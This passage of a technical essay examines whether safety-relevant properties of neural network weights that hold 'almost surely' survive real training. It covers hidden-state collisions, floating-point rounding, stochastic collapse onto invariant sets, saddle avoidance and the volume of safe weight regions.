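A continuous range of inputs is worse, since it contains uncountably many pairs. Suppose f(x) = wx + vx², with w and v independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Two different inputs x and y collide, meaning f(x) = f(y), exactly when w + v(x + y) = 0. For any fixed pair, this is a line in the plane of weights, which has probability zero. But some pair in [0, 1] collides whenever −w/v lies between 0 and 2, which happens for 37.5 per cent of weight settings. A safety-relevant condition on the weights can therefore have probability zero for each fixed input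 but positive probability of holding for some input.

The argument requires the starting weights to have a density on all of weight space. Many implementations start every bias at exactly zero and every normalization scale at exactly one, which confines the start to a lower-dimensional subspace. The argument can probably be repaired, because the trained state is still an analytic function of the randomly initialized weights, but someone would have to show that, for each pair of prompts, at least one start of this kind gives the two prompts different states after training.

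A similar problem arises with Adam, a popular optimizer that keeps running averages of past gradients. Von Strauss argues that Adam also preserves densities if we treat these averages as extra coordinates alongside the weights. But the averages normally start at exactly zero, so the initial distribution has no density in the larger space either.

The run must also be finite, because the limit of infinitely many steps can lie in a null set. The learning rate must not be one of the special values for which a single step maps a set of positive volume to a null set.

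Finally, training must not force weights onto a boundary. Von Strauss lists hard projections, clipping and low-precision updates among the operations that the theorem does not cover. Suppose we cap w at ¼ after each step in the dosing example. If w starts greater than b, as it does in half the square, the first step takes w above ¼ and the cap sets it to exactly ¼. Half of the networks then lie on the line w = ¼, even though that line has measure zero.

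Engineers can use this exception to build an exact property into a system instead of hoping that training produces it. The bank can delete the applicant's name before the model reads the application. Two applications that differ only in the name then become the same prompt and get the same answer at every weight setting.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two collections of general text and a collection of Python code, then compared the last-token states of every pair, about five billion pairs in all. They found no collisions in the six models they count in their summary or in the others for which they give results.

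Computers round numbers, so the test counted two states as equal if every coordinate agreed to within a small tolerance. The closest pairs were much further apart than that. These are the smallest distances in four of the models:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
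| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Nikolaou and colleagues also tested cases where collisions seemed most likely. They took the ten prompts whose states were closest together, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and compared the results. For Gemma 3 1B, they compared about 343 billion pairs and again found no collisions. In two larger models, most of the closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

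The theorem would still be true if the closest states were 10⁻¹⁰⁰ apart, too close for a computer using ordinary arithmetic to distinguish. The distances measured in these tests show that the states remain distinct in practice, at least for the prompts in the sample.

The distances also make it possible to recover a prompt from its hidden states. An algorithm called SIPIT tries candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed state, then moves on to the next position. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in 28 seconds each on average. It works if the error in each observed state is less than half the smallest distance between the candidates' states. With positive but extremely small distances, injectivity would still hold, but the algorithm would be useless.

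### Stored weights are a null set

The weight settings that a computer can store form a set of measure zero in Rⁿ, so a property proved for almost every point of Rⁿ could fail for every network that anyone will ever run.

*On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters* (Lee, Park and Aiken, 2023) gives an example of this. Automatic differentiation is how software computes gradients, and earlier work had proved it correct for a large class of programs at almost every real input. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But ReLU has no derivative at 0, and standard software uses the value 0 there, which gives this function a slope of 0 at x = 0. The paper adds up shifted copies of the function, one for each number the computer can store, to build a program that computes a straight line. The software returns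 the wrong slope at every number it can store, even though the theorem about almost every real input is still true.

The injectivity theorem also fails on a computer if prompts can be long enough. The hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates, so at 16 bits per coordinate there are at most 2^65,536 possible states, or about 10^19,728. With the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more prompts of 3,863 tokens than possible states, so some of these prompts must share a final state, whatever the weights are. This problem does not arise in exact arithmetic, which allows infinitely many states.

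Rounding can even turn a probability of zero into a probability of one. After thirty steps, every dosing network is within 0.0032 of the point (½, 0). Rounding both weights to two decimal places moves every network to exactly (0.50, 0.00). All of them then meet the requirement f(x) = ½x, which none met before rounding.

More generally, rounding gives a thin set some width. If w and b are multiples of 0.01 between −2 and 2, there are 401² possible dosing networks, and 301 of them, or 0.187 per cent, satisfy f(1) = 1 exactly. Without rounding, almost the same share of the square lies in the strip where f(1) is within 0.005 of 1, a range as wide as the spacing between stored numbers.

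### A null set that training hit

Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues found a null set that ordinary training did reach. In *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021), they studied whether the value software uses for the derivative of ReLU at 0 affects training. Backpropagation needs this value only when the input to some ReLU unit is exactly zero. In theory, if the starting weights and the step size are random, the choice has no effect on training, with probability one.

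In one experiment, two copies of a network started with the same weights and trained on the same batches of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One copy used 0 for the derivative of ReLU at zero and the other used 1. At 32 bits, the default precision, the copies remained identical until step 65, when the input to a unit was exactly zero. The sum of the differences between their weights then jumped from zero to more than 1, which was too sudden to be a gradual build-up of rounding errors. Repeating the first run gave exactly the same weights, and at 64 bits the copies no longer diverged.

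To see how often this happens, Bertoin and colleagues drew 1,000 random weight settings for a network with three hidden layers of 256 units. For each setting they went through the whole of MNIST and checked whether the choice of derivative changed the gradient on at least one batch:

| Precision | Weight settings affected | Batches affected |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 100% | 0.05% |
| 32 bits | 40% | 0.0002% |
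| 64 bits | 0% | 0% |

Across the experiments, the effect reportedly occurred about half the time at 32 bits. Individual batches were rarely affected, but the changes were large when they were, with a median of 25 times the size of the original gradient at 32 bits.

A rough calculation shows why such a thin set matters. With 768 hidden units and 60,000 MNIST training images, one pass through the data gives about 46 million chances for a unit's input to be exactly zero. At 32 bits, rounding errors are roughly one part in 10⁷ or 10⁸. If each input has one chance in 10⁸ of being rounded to zero, at least one will be zero in about 37 per cent of passes. At 64 bits, rounding errors are around 10⁻¹⁶ and the chance is negligible. Larger networks and datasets provide more chances, and Bertoin and colleagues found that both made the effect more common at 16 and 32 bits.

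The choice could also affect how well a network learned. In the image classifier VGG11, derivatives more than 0.1 away from zero reduced accuracy on new images. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, removed this effect. Language models with analytic activation functions avoid the problem, but they still round their weights and states.

### Counting instead of measuring

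For numbers that a computer can store, we can count the exceptional weight settings directly. Lee and colleagues consider networks in which every unit has its own bias. They prove that, for a given input, the share of storable weight settings at which the network has no derivative is at most

(number of corners in the activation functions) / (number of values a weight can take).

A ReLU unit has one corner, so once we fix all the other weights, at most one value of the unit's bias puts its input exactly there. Each unit is therefore at its corner for at most 1/|M| of the weight settings, where |M| is the number of storable values, and summing over the units gives the bound. Lee and colleagues also construct networks for which the actual share of such settings is at least half the bound, so the bound cannot be much tighter in general.

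For 768 ReLU units and one input, the bound is about 1 in 5.6 million at 32 bits and 1.2 per cent at 16 bits. For several inputs, we multiply the bound by the number of inputs. For all 60,000 MNIST images, this gives about 1 per cent at 32 bits. At 16 bits the bound is above 100 per cent, so it gives no information.

Bertoin and colleagues' figure of 40 per cent is much higher than 1 per cent. Lee and colleagues explain that their bound covers rounding in the stored weights but assumes exact computation. In the experiments, the software also rounded the result of each operation, which gave inputs near a corner many more chances to land on it. When the software stored the weights at 32 bits but computed at 64, the estimated share was zero, as we would expect from the bound.

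The bound also treats every storable number as equally likely. About half of all 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between −1 and 1, so a uniform draw over storable numbers is very different from a uniform draw over an interval. Counting replaces a probability of zero with a positive number, but we still have to choose a distribution over the weights.

### How much rounding a property can survive

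If a property holds by some margin, rounding need not destroy it. Von Strauss proves an exact version of this for collisions. Let m be the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts in a finite set. If a disturbance moves every state by less than m/2, all the states remain distinct. A disturbance that moves states by m/2 can make two of them equal, because it can move the closest pair to their midpoint.

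Rounding each of d coordinates to the nearest multiple of δ moves a state by at most √d·δ/2. It therefore causes no collisions if

δ < m/√d.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, √d is 64. If the coordinates range from −R to R, rounding to 8 bits uses steps of 2R/255, so m must exceed about 0.5R. With 4 bits, the steps are 2R/15, and m must exceed about 8.5R.

von Strauss tested this by running Llama and Qwen models on a large set of prompts at normal precision and then rounding the hidden states. There were no collisions before rounding and none at 8 bits. At 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in its deeper layers. The inequality seems to hold at 8 bits and fails in the deeper layers at 4 bits, which fits this pattern. But the estimate of m leaves out the closest 1 per cent of prompts, so it may be too high, and the inequality does not guarantee that there are no collisions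 at 8 bits.

Rounding the weights has a different effect from rounding the states. Nikolaou and colleagues reduced the weights of several models to 4 bits and found no collisions, because the models still computed their hidden states at higher precision. In the three models they compared, the smallest distance between last-layer states grew by 54 to 109 per cent.

Measuring distances also shows how the separation between states changes during training, which the theorem about densities cannot show. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch and measured the distance from each prompt's state to its nearest neighbour, relative to the average size of the states. The first percentile of these distances stayed around 0.2 throughout training, with no sign that the states were moving closer together.

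A safety property needs the same kind of margin. If the probability of a hazardous reply must stay below 0.001 and a model's highest probability on any prompt is 0.0004, the margin is 0.0006. The model remains safe under any rounding that changes these probabilities by less than that, whether or not the stored weights form a null set. Engineers can compare this margin with the rounding error.

A safety margin is harder to measure than to define, because the highest probability in a sample of prompts is only a lower bound on the highest over all prompts. A sample therefore tends to make the margin look larger than it is, and someone who searches for harmful prompts may find one that nobody tested.

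## Can training be drawn into a set of measure zero?

Training can be drawn into a set of measure zero. A finite run of ordinary gradient steps almost surely misses any given null set, but the limit of an endless run can lie in one with probability one. A null set can attract or repel training, depending on whether a typical step shrinks or stretches the distance between the weights and the set.

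### Convergence to a line

Suppose the dosing network f(x) = wx + b has one training example, output 1 at x = 1, so the loss is ½(w + b − 1)². The parameters that fit it perfectly form the line w + b = 1, which has measure zero. Each gradient descent step leaves w − b unchanged, as in the earlier example with a single training point, and multiplies w + b − 1 by 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate.

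With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance to the line by 0.8, so after 50 steps the distance is 0.000014 times its initial value. The distribution of the weights still has a density after any finite number of steps, so the weights lie on the line with probability zero, but in the limit they lie on it with probability one.

In the limit, probability can move from an open set to a closed one, such as a line. If we call the network safe when f(1) < 1, seven-eighths of the starting points are safe. They stay safe at every finite step because each step multiplies w + b − 1 by 0.8, which doesn't change its sign. But every limit has f(1) = 1, so none is safe. With η = 0.6, the factor is −0.2, so the dose at x = 1 alternates between too high and too low.

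Larger networks have a surface of perfect fits instead of a line. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) considers networks with more weights than training examples. With n weights, d examples and one output, the weights with zero loss usually form a smooth surface of dimension n − d. Each example supplies one equation, and Sard's theorem implies that for almost every list of target outputs, each equation removes exactly one dimension. A network with a million weights and 10,000 examples would have a surface of 990,000 dimensions, which still has measure zero.

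"Usually" here refers to the data. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) restates the theorem for several outputs, as holding "possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data set". The surface can also be empty, but Cooper proves that it isn't if the network is wide enough.

So the set of weights that fit the data exactly has measure zero, and training moves toward it because the loss measures how far the network is from an exact fit. The result assumes a squared-error loss. A softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly one, so a language model cannot fit its training data perfectly at any finite weights if each context has a single correct next token.

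### Landing exactly on the set

When η = ½, the factor 1 − 2η is zero, so a single step moves every starting point onto the line w + b = 1 and the distribution of the parameters loses its density. This is one of the special learning rates that the theorem about finite runs has to exclude. At η = 0.499 the distribution still has a density, though one step removes 99.8 per cent of each point's distance from the line.

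Engineers can also produce exact equalities on purpose. An L1 penalty adds λ|w| to the loss for each weight w, where λ sets the penalty's strength. If the rest of the loss is ½(w − a)², the minimum is at a − λ when a is above λ, at a + λ when a is below −λ, and at exactly 0 for every a in between. With λ = ½ and a uniform between −1 and 1, the minimum is at exactly 0 with probability ½. A squared penalty, ½λw², puts the minimum at a/(1 + λ), which is zero only if a is zero.

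Ordinary gradient steps on a loss with an L1 penalty usually jump back and forth across zero without landing on it. A proximal step can produce exact zeros. It takes a gradient step on the rest of the loss, then moves each weight towards zero by ηλ (the learning rate times the penalty coefficient), stopping at zero if it gets there. The second move sends every weight in [−ηλ, ηλ] to zero, so the weights need not have a density afterwards.

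Training with a penalty on |w| can put the dosing network f(x) = wx + b into a safe set of measure zero. The dose stays at or below 1 for every real x only if w is exactly 0. Suppose the network is trained on two examples, with output 0.5 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 1, using squared-error loss, a penalty of 0.1|w| and step size η = ½. Starting from w = 1 and b = 0, proximal steps shrink w to 0.003 by the eleventh step and to exactly 0 at the twelfth, where it stays. The bias b converges to 0.55, so the dose is constant and safe for every x. Without the penalty, training converges to 0.1x + 0.5, which exceeds 1 for every x above 5.

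### When the limit is a fractal

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can be drawn towards a set of measure zero even when it never converges. For example, suppose a network has a single weight x and two training examples, with losses ½x² and ½(x − 1)². The average loss is lowest at x = ½. At each step, SGD picks one example at random and moves x a fraction η of the way towards 0 or 1. The two losses have different minima, so x keeps moving, but the share of time it spends in each region approaches a fixed value. These limiting shares define the limit law.

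With η = ½, a step takes x to x/2 or to x/2 + ½. This shifts the binary digits of x one place to the right and puts a random 0 or 1 in the first place. In the long run every digit is a fair coin toss, so the limit law is uniform on [0, 1].

With η = ⅔, a step takes x to x/3 or to x/3 + ⅔. In base 3, this shifts the digits and puts a 0 or a 2 in front. After k steps from a start in [0, 1], x lies in one of 2ᵏ intervals of length 3⁻ᵏ, whose total length is (⅔)ᵏ, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ after 50 steps. The distribution of x converges to the Cantor distribution, which gives probability one to a null set, the numbers with a base-3 expansion that uses only 0s and 2s.

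SGD can also miss a set of positive volume. In this example, let the network be safe if x is between 0.4 and 0.6. This safe set fills a fifth of the interval and contains the minimum of the average loss. But after the first step x is never in the middle third, so it is never in the safe set. Even a run that starts at ½ moves to 1/6 or 5/6 on its first step. If every step used both examples, with the same learning rate, x would converge to ½ and the network would be safe.

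*Fractal Structure and Generalization Properties of Stochastic Optimization Algorithms* (Camuto, Deligiannidis and colleagues, 2021) uses an equivalent pair of losses as its first example. It treats SGD as an iterated function system, a set of maps applied in random order. If the maps shrink distances on average, meaning that the average logarithm of their stretching factors is negative, the weights have a unique limiting distribution. This distribution often sits on a fractal, whose dimension need not be a whole number. In the two-example case with η above ½, each step doubles the number of intervals and multiplies their length by 1 − η, so the dimension is log 2 / log(1/(1 − η)). This is 0.63 for η = ⅔ and 0.30 for η = 0.9.

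For linear regression with n examples, batches of size b and a squared penalty of strength λ, Camuto and colleagues bound the dimension by log(n/b) / log(1/(1 − ηλ)) if the learning rate η is small enough. With 1,000 batches, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, the bound is about 690,000. A model with a million weights therefore has a limit law that gives probability one to a set of measure zero. For a model with 100,000 weights, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds the number of weights.

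A learning rate below ½ gives a contraction factor above ½. For almost every such factor, the limit law for two maps of this kind has a density, according to *Dynamical Systems and Numerical Analysis* (2010), but there are exceptions. Shirokoff and Zaleski's *Convergence of Markov Chains for Constant Step-size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) credits Paul Erdős with showing that the law can be singular, meaning that all its probability lies in a null set. One exception is a contraction factor of 0.618…, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which corresponds to η ≈ 0.382. At this rate, moving towards 0, 0 and 1 in turn takes x to the same place as moving towards 1, 1 and 0. Such coincidences repeat at every scale and concentrate the probability on a null set, though that set has points in every part of the interval.

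Researchers often approximate SGD with a diffusion, a continuous process driven by Gaussian noise. For the two-example network, the diffusion gives a bell curve centred on ½. At η = ⅔, its density is highest where SGD never goes. Shirokoff and Zaleski report that the approximation can be wrong about the number of limit laws as well as their smoothness. It is more accurate at small learning rates, and if the rate shrinks to zero slowly enough, x converges to ½.

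Deep networks often violate the assumption that the maps shrink distances on average. Gradient descent tends to reach the "edge of stability", where the loss surface's greatest curvature is around 2/η, with η the learning rate, and steps start to overshoot. Distances then grow in some directions, so training may wander chaotically over a set instead of settling at a point. If shrinkage in other directions outweighs this growth, the set still has a lower dimension than weight space. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) studies this case and estimates its own version of the set's dimension for small networks and for GPT-2.

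### Noise that vanishes on the set

In the two-example network, the random steps stay large everywhere, so x cannot settle. It can settle if the noise shrinks as the weights approach a set. Suppose each step multiplies x by 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chance. The average factor is 1, so the average of x never changes. But a typical run has about equal numbers of the two factors, and each pair multiplies x by 0.75. After 100 steps, a typical value is 0.75⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷, of the starting value. Only about one run in 300 ends above where it began, and a few enormous values keep the average at its starting value.

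Gradient descent produces factors like these when every example's loss has zero slope at the same point. For a loss of ½ax², a step multiplies x by 1 − ηa. With η = 1, two examples with a = −0.6 and a = 0.5 give factors of 1.6 and 0.5. Their average loss is −0.025x², which has a maximum at 0. Gradient descent on the average loss multiplies x by 1.05 per step, so x grows to 131 times its starting value after 100 steps. SGD multiplies a typical value by 0.8 every two steps, so after 100 steps it has shrunk to 0.000014 of its starting value. The noise in SGD has made the maximum of the average loss an attractor.

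Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stochastic Collapse* that this happens in neural networks. They start from invariant sets, which SGD cannot leave once inside, whatever batches it draws. For example, splitting the slope of the dosing network into two layers gives f(x) = vux + b. The gradient for u then contains a factor v, and the gradient for v contains a factor u. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero too, so the weights stay at zero.

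If a hidden unit's activation function is zero at zero and all the weights into and out of it, including its bias, are zero, gradient descent keeps those weights at zero. Two hidden units in one layer with identical weights also stay identical, because they receive identical gradients. Both kinds of invariant set have measure zero, and a network in either kind computes a function that a network with one fewer unit could compute. A network with three hidden layers of 256 units has 768 sets of the first kind and 97,920 of the second.

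To find out when such a set attracts, Chen and colleagues approximate SGD near it by geometric Brownian motion,

dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB,

where θ is the distance from the set, μ is the rate at which the average gradient pushes θ outwards, and ζ is the strength of the noise. The logarithm of θ drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2, so the set attracts if μ < ζ²/2. The noise term grows with the learning rate, which means that a high enough rate can make a saddle or even a maximum attractive. In their example, the loss ¼(θ² − 1)² has minima at 1 and −1 and a maximum at 0. Once ζ exceeds √2, the limit law puts all its probability at 0.

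A set is "attractive" if a run that starts close enough to it stays close with a probability as near to one as we like. Some runs may never reach it. In several dimensions, Chen and colleagues prove only a sufficient condition for a set to be attractive.

Continuous symmetries have a similar effect. Suppose f(x) = uvx is trained on one input, x = 1, whose target output is 0 or 1 with equal chance. If g is the error on the current example, a gradient step multiplies u² − v² by exactly 1 − η²g². With full batches, the average error goes to zero and u² − v² stops changing, so the final weights depend on the starting weights. With one example per step, g stays near ½ or −½. For η = 0.1, the factor is then about 0.9975, and 10,000 steps reduce u² − v² to about 10⁻¹¹ of its initial value. The weights approach the lines u = v and u = −v, which have measure zero, even though the average loss depends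 only on uv. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) proves a general result of this kind, in which SGD ends at solutions that do not depend on the starting weights.

### Collapse in trained networks

Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. They counted a unit as vanished if its weights were below 10 per cent of the largest in its layer, and two units as identical if their weights differed by less than 10 per cent of their size. After 100,000 to a million steps, several layers contained large clusters of nearly identical units. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units, while batch size had a more complicated effect than the theory suggests.

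These thresholds define regions of positive volume around the invariant sets, so the experiments show only that training gets close to these measure-zero sets. Getting close is enough for most purposes, because a unit with tiny weights contributes almost nothing to the output.

Collapse also affects what a network learns. In a simplified model of linear networks, Chen and colleagues found that the network never learns a pattern in the data whose strength is below a threshold proportional to the learning rate and the noise. Many such patterns are accidents of the training sample, so ignoring them can help on new data. The image classifiers that trained longer at a high learning rate had fewer distinct units and, after the rate dropped, better test accuracy. But the same mechanism would suppress a safety behaviour that depended on an equally weak pattern.

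Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, find that subnetworks merge over time in discrete steps, sometimes in whole groups. They also bound the chance that a pair of units separates again. Under one version of their condition, this chance is at most 1 per cent when the pair's squared distance is 1/10,000 of the escape threshold.

Their analysis also shows that noise of equal strength in k directions away from the set traps the weights on its own only when k = 1. In one dimension, a random step is as likely to lead towards the set as away from it. In many dimensions, most of a random step is at right angles to the line back to the set, which increases the distance from the set. A hidden unit with 100 incoming weights, 100 outgoing weights and a bias has 201 directions away from the set where it vanishes. For such a unit, collapse requires noise concentrated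 in a few directions, or an inward push from the loss or from weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Ramachandran and Sra also give sufficient conditions for trapping under Adam and under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. They measure the Adam condition on a transformer trained on modular arithmetic. With AdamW, they observe that weight decay contributes to the merging.

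### Null sets that repel

The best-known results about null sets and training show that training avoids some of them. A saddle point is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. It is strict if the matrix of second derivatives has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss curves downwards in some direction. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to any particular strict saddle.

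One of their examples is the loss ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has a saddle at (0, 0) and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − η and, when y is small, multiplies y by about 1 + η. If y starts at exactly zero, training converges to the saddle. From any other starting point near the saddle, y grows and training moves away from it. The starting points that lead to the saddle therefore form the line y = 0, which has measure zero.

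The general proof has three steps:

1. At a strict saddle, the training map stretches distances in at least one direction. By the stable manifold theorem, the points that stay near the saddle forever lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than weight space, so they form a null set.
2. Any run that converges to the saddle must be on this surface from some step T onwards. Its starting point is therefore one that T steps of training send to the surface.
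3. As in the proof for finite runs, these starting points form a null set for each T if the training map never flattens a region. Their union over all T is then null too.

The theorem requires a twice-differentiable loss, a random initialization whose distribution has a density, and a learning rate below 1/L, where L is the maximum rate at which the gradient can change. The limit on the learning rate ensures that a training step cannot map a set of positive measure to a set of measure zero. If there are countably many saddles and all of them are strict, then with probability 1 a run either fails to converge or converges to a local minimum.

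Later work relaxed these assumptions. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) allows saddles that form continuous families, and *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) covers other algorithms that use only gradients. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026) allows learning rates that shrink to zero, as long as their sum is infinite.

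Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, drop the upper limit on the learning rate and prove the result for almost every rate. They also give an example showing that some rates must be excluded. Their smooth loss has a strict saddle at the origin and equals half the squared distance from the origin everywhere outside a circle of radius 2. With η = 1, one step takes every point outside the circle exactly to the saddle. The step collapses a whole region to a point, just as η = ½ collapses the plane onto the line w + b = 1.

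The saddle must also be strict. The loss x³ has a flat point at 0 that isn't a minimum, but it isn't strict because the curvature there is zero. With η = ⅓, a step takes x to x − x², so every start between 0 and 1 converges to 0. Neural networks also have some non-strict saddles. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves that certain non-strict saddles are avoided and conjectures a broader version, which would have wide consequences for networks without activation functions.

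Even when gradient descent avoids a saddle in the limit, it can take a very long time to escape. For the loss x² − y² with step size η = ¼, each step halves x and multiplies y by 1.5. Starting from y = 10⁻⁶, y takes 35 steps to reach 1, and from y = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ it takes 568. A single saddle therefore causes little delay unless the start is extraordinarily close to the line y = 0.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, built a loss on which gradient descent passes d saddles in turn. As it escapes from one saddle, it gets closer to the line that leads into the next, so each escape takes longer than the one before by a constant factor. If the first took 10 steps and the factor were 2, the fiftieth would take about 6 × 10¹⁵ steps. If the starting point is drawn uniformly from a cube, then with probability one gradient descent stays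 away from every minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. Adding a small random push whenever the gradient is small reduces the time to a polynomial in d.

The same delay occurs when engineers lower the learning rate after a stochastic collapse. The lower rate can turn an attracting set into a repelling one, but the closer the weights have come to the set, the longer they take to leave. A network can therefore finish training close to a null set even though the set now repels it.

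### What decides between attraction and repulsion

To tell whether a null set attracts or repels, we can average the logarithm of the factor by which each step multiplies a small distance from the set. Mathematicians call this average the transverse Lyapunov exponent. A negative exponent means that nearby weights typically approach the set, and a positive one means that they typically leave. With several directions away from the set there are several exponents, and a single positive one is enough to drive almost every nearby start away. These are the exponents for the simple cases above:

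| Null set | Training | Factor per step | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line w + b = 1 | Full batch, η = 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| Line w = b | The same | 1 | 0 |
| Point x = 0, a maximum of the average loss | Full batch, η = 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Point x = 0, the same maximum | One example at a time, η = 1 | 1.6 or 0.5 | −0.11 |
| Line y = 0, leading to the saddle | Full batch, η = 0.1 | 1.1 near the saddle | 0.10 |

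The set has zero volume in every row, so volume cannot explain the differences. The two rows for x = 0 have the same set and the same average loss. Their results differ because of noise that vanishes at x = 0. Noise that stays strong in every direction has the opposite effect and pushes SGD off strict saddles.

Training never changes w − b, so it moves the parameters neither toward the line w = b nor away from it. The same could easily be true of a safety property that requires an exact equality the training loss doesn't measure. A small change to the procedure can make training approach the line. With weight decay of strength 0.01 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies w − b by 0.999, which reduces it to about 0.00005 of its initial value in 10,000 steps.

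Training can avoid one set of measure zero and converge to another. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) proves a theorem about a continuous version of gradient descent for a network with two ReLU units. From almost every starting point, training avoids the strict saddles and converges to one of two global minima, which differ only in the order of the units. The set of saddles and the pair of minima both have measure zero, so the theorem is not evidence that training avoids such sets in general.

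A set with negative exponents does not necessarily attract every nearby starting point. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained a network with two hidden units and four weights by full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 2.7. On the plane where the two units are identical, training moves chaotically and never settles. The exponents for the two directions away from the plane are −0.019 and −0.181, so the set of starting points that converge to the plane has positive four-dimensional volume. But the plane also contains a null set of points near which training pushes weights away from the plane. Weights that pass close to one of these points can escape to a different plane or to infinity.

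The starting points that lead to the plane then form a "riddled" set, meaning that each has other starting points arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. Like a fat Cantor set, it has positive volume but contains no ball. Halving the chance that a small error in the starting weights changes the destination would require making the error almost 10,000 times smaller.

Ly and Gong found similar signs in deep networks. They trained a VGG-12 image classifier on handwritten digits, half of them with corrupted labels, from a grid of 65,025 starting points in one plane of weight space. The runs ended near 1,772 different null sets, each with its own combination of vanished units. In further tests around one starting point, changing the weights by the smallest amount the computer could represent changed where training ended 48 per cent of the time. Networks from almost identical starts disagreed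 on about 2.9 per cent of their predictions, and making the starts more similar did not reduce the disagreement.

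## What does the volume of the safe set predict?

The volume of the safe set predicts how often training produces safe networks only if training picks weights roughly in proportion to volume. Experiments on small networks support this proportionality as an approximation, but some also show training reaching networks that random sampling would rarely find. Even where the approximation holds, the prediction depends on the relative volumes of safe and unsafe weights that fit the training data.

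### Volume depends on the coordinates

If we describe the same networks in different coordinates, null sets stay null but volumes can change. On any bounded region, a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse stretches volumes by at most a finite factor C. If boxes of total volume δ cover a set, their images have total volume at most about Cδ, which still shrinks to zero with δ. A set of positive volume keeps a positive volume, but it can become much larger or smaller.

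A ReLU network with ten inputs, ten hidden units, one output and no biases has 100 weights leading into the hidden units and 10 leading out. Doubling the first 100 and halving the other 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but multiplies volumes in weight space by 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷. The same rescaling also preserves the function of every nearby network. The region of similar behaviour around the rescaled network is therefore about 10²⁷ times as large as the region around the original, although the two networks give the same output on every input.

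This kind of rescaling can change several measures of a minimum's flatness, or how slowly the loss rises around it, without changing what the network does. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017), Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues used this fact to challenge the popular idea that flat minima generalize better to new data than sharp ones. Researchers have since proposed measures that don't change when whole layers are rescaled, but according to *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), rescaling the weights of individual units can still change them.

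Volume is sometimes less sensitive to rescaling the weights than other measures of flatness. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, give an example with one weight in each of two layers, where multiplying one weight by α and the other by 1/α doesn't change the area of the region around the minimum. The area stays the same because the layers have the same number of weights. If the first layer has p weights and the second has q, the same rescaling changes the volume by a factor of α^(p−q).

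The same rescaling explains why the safe share of weight space is defined only relative to a distribution. Safety depends only on behaviour, so rescaling maps the safe set onto itself. In the ten-unit network, the safe set's volume V must therefore equal 2⁹⁰V, so V is either zero or infinite. The same is true of the unsafe set. A Gaussian distribution over the weights gives both sets a finite measure, but their ratio depends on which Gaussian is chosen.

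### How much volume lies near a null set

The weights that fit a dataset exactly usually form a null set, so volume cannot rank one perfect fit above another. But training stops at a small positive loss, and some null sets have far more low-loss volume around them than others. Here are three losses for two weights x and y between −1 and 1, a square of area 4:

| Loss | Where the loss is zero | Area with loss ≤ 0.0001 | Area with loss ≤ 0.000001 |
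|---|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | A point | 0.0003 | 0.000003 |
| x² | A line | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| x²y² | Two crossing lines | 0.22 | 0.03 |

When a two-layer network with slope xy has to learn a slope of 0, its loss is x²y², which is small wherever either weight is close to zero. A one-layer network with a single slope w between −1 and 1 has the loss w², and 1 per cent of its weight settings have a loss of at most 0.0001. For the two-layer network, 5.6 per cent of the settings do. Both networks can produce the same slopes, so the extra layer by itself makes a slope this close to zero 5.6 times as likely in a random draw of the weights.

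Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how fast such volumes shrink. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights near a minimum whose loss is less than ε above it. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives the rule for small ε:

V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

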